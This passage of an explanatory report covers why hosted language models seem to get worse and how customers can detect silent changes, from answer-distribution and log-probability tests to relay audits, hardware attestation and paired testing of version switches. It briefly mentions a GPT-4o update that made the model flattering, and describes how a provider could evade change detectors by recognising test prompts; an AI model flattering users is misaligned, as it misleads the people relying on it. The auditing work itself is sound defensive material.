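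Complaints about GPT-6 Astra started within days of its release, and by OpenAI's own account some were justified. Besides the trouble with old skills, 财闻 reports two faults that OpenAI fixed by 12 September. An optional experiment in managing the model's context could make the model stop early or reply to old messages, and affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured serving engines also measurably reduced quality for the small share of traffic they handled.

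It is much less clear that Astra declined for everyone. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reports that an app update on 15 September reduced the problems but did not end them. Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article relies on forum posts and includes no measurements to support this.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) had published results for Astra on 9 September. They can't show whether the model got worse after its launch, which would take the same tests at two different times. They do suggest why some people were disappointed from the start:

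| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 69% | 60% |
| Reasoning over professional documents (GDP.pdf) | 31% | 27% |
| Work tasks from 44 occupations (GDPval-AA v2) | About 45 Elo points lower | – |
| Turns per task on GDPval-AA v2 | 24 | 45 |

On the usual scale of Elo, a rating system from chess, a 45-point deficit means losing about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. A person who mostly gave Sol that kind of work could have found Astra slightly worse on the first day, and could easily have taken its shorter effort for laziness, even if every server was working properly.

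Chance also produces bad days. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a user gives it ten a day, it will fail at least half of them on about 3.3% of days. That user has a 63% chance of at least one such day in a month. Among 100,000 similar users, about 3,300 will have one today, and if they all post about it, it will look like an outage. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs programming tasks every day and reports how much the success rate must change before the change is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 test cases, the rate must move by about 13.8 percentage points, with 350 by 4.8, and with 1,400 by 2.3. Few people give an agent 50 comparable tasks in a week, let alone record the results.

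Trust can make a system seem to decline, because people give harder work to a tool that has done well. The success rate then falls, as with the photographed invoices, even though the system is no worse at either the easier or the harder tasks. A system can also seem to decline as its novelty wears off. In the first week a user notices what the model can do, and by the third month they recognise its habitual mistakes. They feel let down but may understand the system more accurately than before.

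According to 快科技, complaints of this kind follow nearly every major release within days. If so, complaints alone are weak evidence. They are stronger evidence when many users report the same odd symptom, as Claude Code's users did with its forgetfulness, or when the trouble starts on one date or affects one route to the model. A team that finds a bug still has to show that it caused what people noticed, because a service this complicated probably always has a few bugs, and a week of hard searching will find one.

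### When users want the old character back

Some users object to a change even if the new model answers more questions correctly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT and automatically moved their users to newer versions. *ChatGPT Got Worse and OpenAI Is Hoping You Don’t Notice*, a partisan and fairly weak source from Roborhythms, reports that the slogan #Keep4o trended on Reddit and X within days. One user organised a survey of GPT-4o's supporters to present to OpenAI.

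OpenAI's justification was that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Roborhythms objects that most people never choose a model at all, so the figure includes only those who cared enough to choose one. That group may not be small, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people.

These people kept selecting the old model even though newer ones were in the same menu, and accuracy alone does not easily explain that choice. An October 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum had been a complaint about GPT-4o's loss of "narrative and psychological depth", and many of the protesters probably also wanted a familiar manner of writing and responding. Someone who has written half a novel with a model, or who talks to it most evenings, loses something when a more capable one replaces it. The compatibility score counts only right answers,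 so it cannot measure this loss.

That is a real loss, but users' affection for a model is poor evidence that it is dependable. Users in OpenAI's A/B test also responded well to the update that made GPT-4o flattering, so a provider that preserved whatever people had grown attached to would have preserved the flattery too.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Companies want customers to trust their products more, and researchers long focused on increasing trust too. Mehrotra and colleagues note that interest in calibrating trust grew slowly compared with interest in promoting it. Yet the accidents they list include cases of both excessive and insufficient trust. They cite a railway crew that neglected speed limits as an example of misused automation, and they link a train accident in Baltimore partly to operators who trusted their control systems too little.

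When a system changes, a user can trust it too much in some cases and too little in others. After the worst-case update, a player who follows Marvin's old pattern accepts 80% of its recommendations, and a player who has learned the new pattern accepts 85%. A survey of how much they trusted Marvin would show almost no difference between them. But the first player earns 0.2 cents per object and the second earns 3.4, because the first accepts Marvin's new mistakes and wastes effort on objects that Marvin now gets right. Telling the first player to trust Marvin more, or to trust it less, would leave most of the problem in place.

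The clerks at the accounts office are in the same position after an update, so for a week or two it would make sense to move some of their checking from the handwritten credit notes to the invoices they had stopped looking at. If the new version now misreads 5% of those invoices, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one mistake.

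## Telling from outside whether it is still the same system

The clerks can shift their checking after an update only if they know that there has been one. If the provider makes a silent change, the office has to detect it from the answers, or from whatever information comes with them. It may want to know three different things:

- whether anything in the serving stack has changed;
- whether the change affects invoices;
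- whether the provider is concealing it.

The office needs separate evidence of whether the system has changed and whether its results have changed. A provider can move a model to new chips without altering any invoice total, but a new system prompt can ruin the office's results even if the provider announces it openly.

### What a model name would have to guarantee

The office needs a property that Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. A name *i* is stable over a context *C* if the configuration it reaches, *r*(*i*; *c*), is the same on every occasion *c* in *C*. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. If the name is stable, a test result is "bound" to it. Otherwise, the result may still be true of the system that the tester reached, but nobody can get back to that system to use the result or check it.

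The office can rely on its 300 clean invoices only if the name refers to the same system for the office's own account from the day of the test until the last invoice that goes unchecked because of it. It doesn't matter which system the name refers to in another country.

Git, the program most software developers use to track versions, has names that differ in how reliably they refer to the same version. A branch name moves to newer versions by design, a tag should stay where it is but someone can move it, and a commit hash always refers to the same content. A model alias resembles a branch and a dated snapshot resembles a tag, but hosted models have no equivalent of the commit hash.

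The closest thing to a way of telling from outside whether a system has changed has been OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a short code returned with each response that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes under six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, in batches of 100.

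| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest snapshot, two responses picked at random would share a fingerprint less than a fifth of the time.

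A changed fingerprint does not prove changed behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it might change whenever a request lands on a different group of machines running the same weights. The survey counted fingerprints but did not compare answers. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the fingerprints don't show which differences were material. The survey is good evidence that customers cannot use the fingerprint as a version number, but weak evidence that the snapshots drifted.

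The fingerprints did carry some information. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface.

### Comparing samples of answers

Without a reliable version label, a tester has to judge from a system's answers whether it has changed. Even an unchanged system can answer the same request differently, so one different answer proves little. The tester has to compare the distributions of answers collected at different times.

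In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether a service is running the same model as a reference by comparing their answers. They use about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy the tester runs from the published weights. For a closed model, the reference has to be an earlier sample from the same endpoint.

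Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 50%. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20 percentage points

If both sets came from one distribution, answers would match about equally well within and across the sets, and the result would be close to zero. To check whether a result of 20 could be due to chance, the tester can run a permutation test, which means pooling all the answers to each prompt, splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If 8 of those 1,000 random splits give a result of 20 or more, the p-value is 0.8%.

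In simulations, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) or a hidden watermark in the text. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could also usually detect a little extra training on program code, even though all the test prompts were short Wikipedia excerpts, so the training had changed the model's behaviour on text far removed from code.

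In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication.

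A system can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart only because they were wrong in different ways.

### Tracking token probabilities

Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 a year with Gao's test and $0.14 with their own method.

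It works only where the provider returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records these numbers for the top 5 to 20 candidates. They wobble a little from request to request, so the tester averages them over several requests in each of two periods. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

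*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

A permutation test again gives the p-value. One letter is enough because training and quantisation usually alter nearly all the weights, which changes the probabilities for almost any prompt. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Over a range of mostly small changes, its AUROC (the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one) was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test.

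Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months of 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes were to open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. Fireworks's endpoints had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year.

The field study counted a change only if *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. To meet the second condition, a typical token's probability has to move by a factor of about 2.7. The study would therefore have missed many of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, so its count of 37 is probably too low. The number of changes that mattered may still be less than 37. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably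 because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

The study found no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints a few months later. The periods differ, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that most of those fingerprints did not reflect large changes in behaviour. The OpenAI endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, finding no changes in that time is still compatible with a rate of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

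Chauvin's team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method's main weakness is that most providers don't return the numbers it needs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, by accident or on purpose. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

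### Border inputs

For the remaining endpoints, a tester sees only the generated text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get much more information from this text by choosing prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. They call these prompts border inputs and the method B3IT.

Suppose an update raises the top token's score by 0.01 relative to the runner-up. The table shows the effect, calculated with the softmax formula, on a prompt where one token clearly leads and on a prompt where the top two are tied.

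| Prompt | Gap between the top two scores | Top token's share at temperature 1 | Top token's share at temperature 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, before | 2.00 | 88.08% | 100% |
| Clear winner, after | 2.01 | 88.18% | 100% |
| Tie, before | 0.00 | 50.00% | 50% |
| Tie, after | 0.01 | 50.25% | 99.3% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need roughly 300,000 answers to reliably tell a probability of 50.25% from 50%. At the very low temperature, ten are usually enough, because ten answers to the tied prompt would all be the same about once in 500 attempts before the update and more than 93% of the time afterwards. A prompt with one clearly most likely token wouldn't reveal the update at that temperature, because the model gives the same token before and after.

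Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one top token. For a prompt with tied top tokens, it grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights. Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and server traffic shifts them slightly. Without these effects, ties ought to be extremely rare.

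To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. For up to five of these, the tester collects 50 reference answers. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. Three answers to a single prompt would be far too few, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all of five prompts is only about one in 1,000, provided the answers to different prompts vary independently.

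A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate, earlier trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found that eight had changed, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. Together AI's changelog publicly confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

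Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes have become more frequent.

A new model has new border inputs, so after a large change the tester has to search again. The method also fails where a provider hides the reasoning that comes before the answer, as happened with two of the endpoints. The search covered only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes the leading models. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also reports that many providers' models behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, for reasons that remain unknown.

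### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That is tolerable for one test, but if the accounts office ran an independent test every day, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Hourly tests on 189 endpoints would produce more than 200 false alarms a day, which helps explain why Chauvin's team required 12 standard deviations. Their rule reduces false alarms, but they give no error rate for it.

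*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a kind of evidence that a tester can check as often as they like. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. A tester can get one by betting against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true.

Suppose the clerk checks invoices one at a time and bets that the error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. The clerk starts with a stake of 1. Each correct total multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each wrong total multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. If the error rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is

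0.99 × (0.95/0.99) + 0.01 × 5 = 1

so the clerk cannot expect to make money. If the rate really has risen to 5%, the stake tends to grow, and it reaches 20 after 90 or so invoices on average. A result called Ville's inequality states that if the rate is still 1% or less, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The clerk can therefore raise the alarm at 20 with no more than a 5% chance of a false one, however many times they look.

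This test can be slow to detect a change. After 300 clean invoices, the stake has shrunk to about four millionths. If an update then raises the error rate to 5%, the clerk will need nearly 400 more invoices to bring the stake up to 20. Starting again with a stake of 1 each month shortens the wait, but then the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each month separately. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, a branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off between false alarms and slow detection.

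*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a running service called Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, and a second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The service compares the new answers with a baseline using a permutation test, then combines the results over time using e-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and takes the newest answers as the next baseline.

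In trials with five deliberate changes, four triggered an alarm at the next check, including a new model version and a new program for running the same model. The fifth, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

The service also compared companies that offered the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which made the model, never changed. Leshin and colleagues concede that an endpoint that sends requests to a mix of machines may be unstable all the time, which is a problem for the customer but not a change. In December the service flagged an endpoint at Parasail, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. The alarm was correct, but it doesn't show that any customer got worse answers.

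### Whether the change matters for one task

The detectors that use the prompt "x" are useful because they react to almost any change. For the same reason, an alarm from one of them is weak evidence that invoice processing has changed. The absence of an alarm does not guarantee that invoice processing is unaffected either, since a provider might alter a filter or a retrieval step that a one-letter prompt never triggers.

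Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour instead. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for how toxic it is. A small neural network studies the scores from earlier batches and places bets on how the old and new versions will differ in the next one. If *φ* is the network's bet, and *b* and *b*′ are the old and new versions' scores on a prompt, the stake is multiplied by

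(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*)

The tester chooses the tolerance *ε*. If *ε* is zero, any lasting difference in scores will eventually earn the bettor a large profit. A larger *ε* reduces the return on every bet, so the bettor doesn't profit from differences smaller than the tolerance.

Richter's team gradually removed the safety training from three small models and tested whether the method could detect the change. Even for the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, it detected the change within 2,000 prompts almost 80% of the time. When the model had not changed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. Detecting larger changes took only hundreds of prompts.

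The office would score each answer by whether the total is right. This would measure what the office cares about, but it takes many more checked invoices than a border-input test takes tokens. The office also needs the old version's scores. If the provider has retired that version, the office can score only the answers it saved.

If a language model judges the system's answers, the judge may have changed too. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with this case, in which a monitor has to separate changes in the system from changes in the judge. It would help to have the judge regrade a few old answers with known human grades, because a judge that now grades them differently must have changed.

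### When someone may be hiding a change

Providers did not disclose most of the changes these studies detected, but the results don't show that any provider disguised one. Together AI published its redirect, while Lambda and Nebius declined to explain theirs.

Resellers have a stronger motive to deceive. A reseller, or relay, takes requests under a well-known model's name and passes them on, and it can keep the difference if it secretly uses a cheaper model. But its customers can compare its output with that of the original maker's endpoint.

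*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a reference endpoint and the one being checked are both prompted to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random strongly favour some options, and these favourites differ between models. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each, compares the counts with a chi-squared test and combines the five p-values in a way that lets one strong result stand out. It very clearly separated all but a few of the pairs among 16 current models. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced, plus up to $0.96 for a one-off reference sample.

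A relay might substitute another model for only some requests. If the advertised model answers 7 in 80% of cases and the substitute does so in 20%, a relay that diverts 30% of requests will return 7 in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of cases. A tester who knows both models' rates can estimate the diverted share from the combined rate, as long as the relay treats test requests like any others.

Miao and colleagues found that even the right model can fail a test if a setting has changed, so a failed test does not prove fraud.

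*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it may give the same wrong answer every time. Of 28 endpoints checked on six platforms, 7 did not match their references. The test raised no false alarms in 16 trials with honest endpoints, but with so few trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, about five of 28 honest endpoints would fail. The audits cost around $0.67 each even for GPT-6 Astra.

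A provider that recognises the test prompts can evade all these tests by answering those prompts with the old model and everything else with the new one. A prompt such as an hourly "x" from the same account isn't hard to spot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reply that this trick would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is probably right about large providers, but it is less reassuring about an anonymous relay.

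Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable patterns of requests. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester gets one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the copy's answers. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. But the tester must be able to run a copy, so the test can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

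Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat a check, and a private set that changes over time. If the private prompts reveal a change but the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also advise spreading the requests over different accounts and locations, but accept that outside tests cannot prove the system is still the same if the provider has worked out which requests are tests.

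### Proof from the hardware

Cryptographic attestation would give customers evidence that does not depend on the answers at all. In outline it works as follows:

1. The provider loads the weights and the serving software into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's own operator cannot read or alter.
2. The chip calculates a measurement of that software, much like a hash, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
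3. The customer or an auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one from the day of the test.
4. The protected area signs each answer with a key tied to the same measurement.

If the measurements match, the old test results came from the system that is answering now. The check needs no test prompts, so a provider cannot evade it by recognising them. The provider can also keep its weights secret from the customer.

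The customer still has to trust the manufacturers (Intel and NVIDIA in one current arrangement) to protect their keys and build sound chips, and the provider to set the system up correctly at the start. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. The customer also has to trust whoever guards the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chip designers have given up resistance to physical attack for speed, so an auditor must assess the machine's surroundings separately, which is awkward when the provider being checked owns the data centre.

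Protection slows the system only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same eight-chip machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced output by about 1% to 3% in well-tuned set-ups and 30% to 40% in badly tuned ones. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives similar figures, with a loss of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost nothing for a large one. Neither set of figures covers everything that protection requires. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the protected system, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that key-management systems at this scale do not yet exist for AI services.

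A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and it reveals nothing else about the model. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

Attestation covers only what the provider includes in the measurement. A router or misuse filter outside the protected area can change without altering the measurement. If everything is inside, every routine patch produces a new measurement, and the customer has to find out whether the patch matters for invoices.

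Attestation also identifies software without showing that it works correctly. In 2025, a compiler fault made Claude's servers drop the most likely token, but only at certain batch sizes. Attestation would have shown customers that the software changed in late August, when engineers removed the workaround. After that, the measurement would have been the same for every request, including those that returned faulty output.

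## Testing and assurance practices for systems that keep changing

When the accounts office learns that its provider has changed something, it must decide whether to keep using the system. The decision is much easier if the office has prepared. Suppose the office now gives the model a harder job than copying totals. The model chooses an expense account for each invoice, such as travel or repairs, and is right for 94% of invoices. An agent then prepares the payments.

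### Saying what would count as a failure

Nobody can test whether a system is reliable without first deciding what it is supposed to do, and under what conditions. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover how the system works as well as its results. If the agent pays the right supplier without authorisation, that is a failure. If the model can't tell which account applies and passes the invoice to a clerk, they count that as a success. (The office would still want a limit on how often this happens, or a model that passed on everything would score perfectly.)

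Failures also differ in cost. As a simple measure of risk, Pan and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. If 6% of invoices go to the wrong account and each costs £5 to correct, the expected cost is 30p an invoice. If one payment in 1,000 goes to a fraudster and costs £4,000, the expected cost is £4 an invoice. The second failure is about 13 times as expensive on average but would hardly change an accuracy score. The average can also mislead, because a small firm might not survive one very large loss.

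The office should then list the conditions its tests cover, including suppliers, languages, file formats, users and the tools the system can call. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out what could go wrong with each part of a system. For AI systems, it also has to cover the connections between parts. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Some of their FMEA entries, adapted to the office, would look like this.

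| What could go wrong | Early sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers send a kind of invoice nobody tested | More invoices that look unlike the test set | Send unfamiliar invoices to a clerk |
| The model invents an expense account | The account is not on the office's list | A program rejects unknown accounts |
| The supplier database changes its format | A jump in tool errors | The agent stops and a clerk takes over |
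| The agent prepares a payment to the wrong bank account | The bank account is not on the approved list | A separate program blocks the payment |

Ordinary invoices may rarely trigger these failures, so engineers also use accelerated tests. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds, which the office could apply by running a year's invoices overnight, blurring the scans and misspelling suppliers' names, or making the database time out. These tests are good at finding weaknesses and checking that the controls work, but they don't measure how often the system fails in normal use, because the office has deliberately made failure more likely.

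### What a fixed version guarantees

A customer can avoid some changes by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias, but model names don't always make the difference clear. On Anthropic's API, claude-opus-4-5 is an alias, while claude-opus-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's chat-latest is more obviously an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company updated it on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly, but recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use.

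Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot, but this promise doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. It says that updates to these components occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour. Claude's routing and sampling bugs of 2025 were in these components, and the users they affected saw more than minor differences. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

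Snapshots also expire. The table compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's changelog for the Gemini API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days for public models | At least 2 weeks for previews; 29 days in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
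| Requests to the old name afterwards | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model |
| A recent example | GPT-5, August 2025 to December 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 to November 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August to October 2026 |

Providers sometimes give less notice than their policies suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January, three months later. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for general models unless safety or compliance requires less, and its list of retirements includes no such reason. A user complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

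Google's redirections are harder to notice. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August, with an introductory price set to last until the end of the year. By 8 October it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog doesn't mention the switch before that date, though Google may have emailed customers. Yu and colleagues found few regressions from this update, so most customers probably lost little.

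The replacement of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a bigger change. On 18 September, Google wrote that it would serve its 2.5 models "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google gave notice on 2 November and redirected requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. The new model handles some settings differently, so some programs may have stopped working while others kept running on a model their owners had never tested.

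For the accounts office, an error would be better than a redirection to the new model. Work would stop for a day, but nobody would mistake the new model's results for the old one's. A company running a customer helpline might prefer the redirection. Providers could serve both by letting them choose in advance.

The rules can differ even between two services from one company. Google stated in May 2026 that requests for retired models on its cloud platform typically return an error. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on the cloud platform, but none on the Gemini API.

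Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Its current models should remain available for at least a year, and GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it is retired, so a customer who always uses snapshots still has to switch models roughly once a year. Waiting can make the change larger. For example, OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, and a customer who keeps GPT-4.1 until it is retired will get all the differences between the two at once.

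Settings and testing tools may disappear along with the old model. Anthropic's newest API version rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Google has deprecated the setting. Customers who relied on a temperature of zero for steadier answers will lose that option, as will anyone using border inputs to detect changes. OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026. The office is therefore safer keeping its test invoices, the correct accounts and the old model's answers in its own files, because nobody can produce those answers again once the provider has shut the old model down.

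### Comparing the old and new versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test a replacement model on their own tasks before they switch. Neither says how many test cases this takes, but it takes more than most people would guess.

Suppose the new version chooses the right account for 91% of invoices instead of 94%. The office tests each version on its own random set of invoices. If the accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of invoices needed for each version is about

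*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, known as its power. With 94% and 91%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1383 / 0.0009, or about 1,200 invoices per version. With 300 per version, the test would miss the fall about seven times in ten.

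The office can do much better by giving both versions the same invoices. Some invoices are hard for any model, and in a paired test they are equally hard for both versions, so they no longer add noise to the comparison. Only the flips matter. Let *b* be the share of invoices that go from right to wrong, and *c* the share that go from wrong to right. The number of invoices needed is now about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

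In every row of the table below, accuracy falls by three percentage points.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 5.5% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 3% | 0% | 250 |

The top row assumes that the versions' mistakes are unrelated. Pairing then doesn't reduce the number of invoices needed per version, but the office can test both versions on one set of 1,200 invoices instead of two. The more the versions agree, the fewer invoices the office needs.

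Suppose a team runs 600 invoices through the old and new versions of a system. The new version gets 30 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these 42 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would then have a probability of 0.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

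Pairing also saves a lot of checking. If both versions choose the same account, they are both right or both wrong, so the invoice cannot be a flip. A clerk only has to check the invoices on which they disagree. These include the 42 flips and, because the old version is wrong on 36 of the 600 invoices, number at most 66. This check shows which version is better, but not how accurate either one is. To measure accuracy, someone still has to check a random sample that includes invoices on which the versions agree.

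Run-to-run variability complicates the count. If the old version would change 2% of its answers on a second run, some of the flips are unrelated to the update. The office can measure this variability by running the old version twice and comparing the answers. Random flips go in both directions, so they tend not to create a false difference in accuracy, but they do increase the number of invoices needed.

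"No significant difference" is weak evidence that the new version is as good, because a small test often misses a real difference. The office should therefore decide before testing how much accuracy it can accept losing. Suppose 12 of the 600 invoices change from right to wrong and another 12 from wrong to right. The measured difference is zero, and the office can be 95% confident that the new version is no more than about 1.3 percentage points worse. That is enough to switch if it can accept a loss of two points, but if it can accept only half a point, it needs to test more invoices.

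An overall result can also hide poor performance in one group. A supplier that sends 5% of the invoices will have about 30 in a set of 600. If the new version gets all 30 right, its error rate for that supplier could still be 10%. The office can add invoices from suppliers for which the system's mistakes would be expensive, as long as it analyses them separately.

### Releasing the new version in stages

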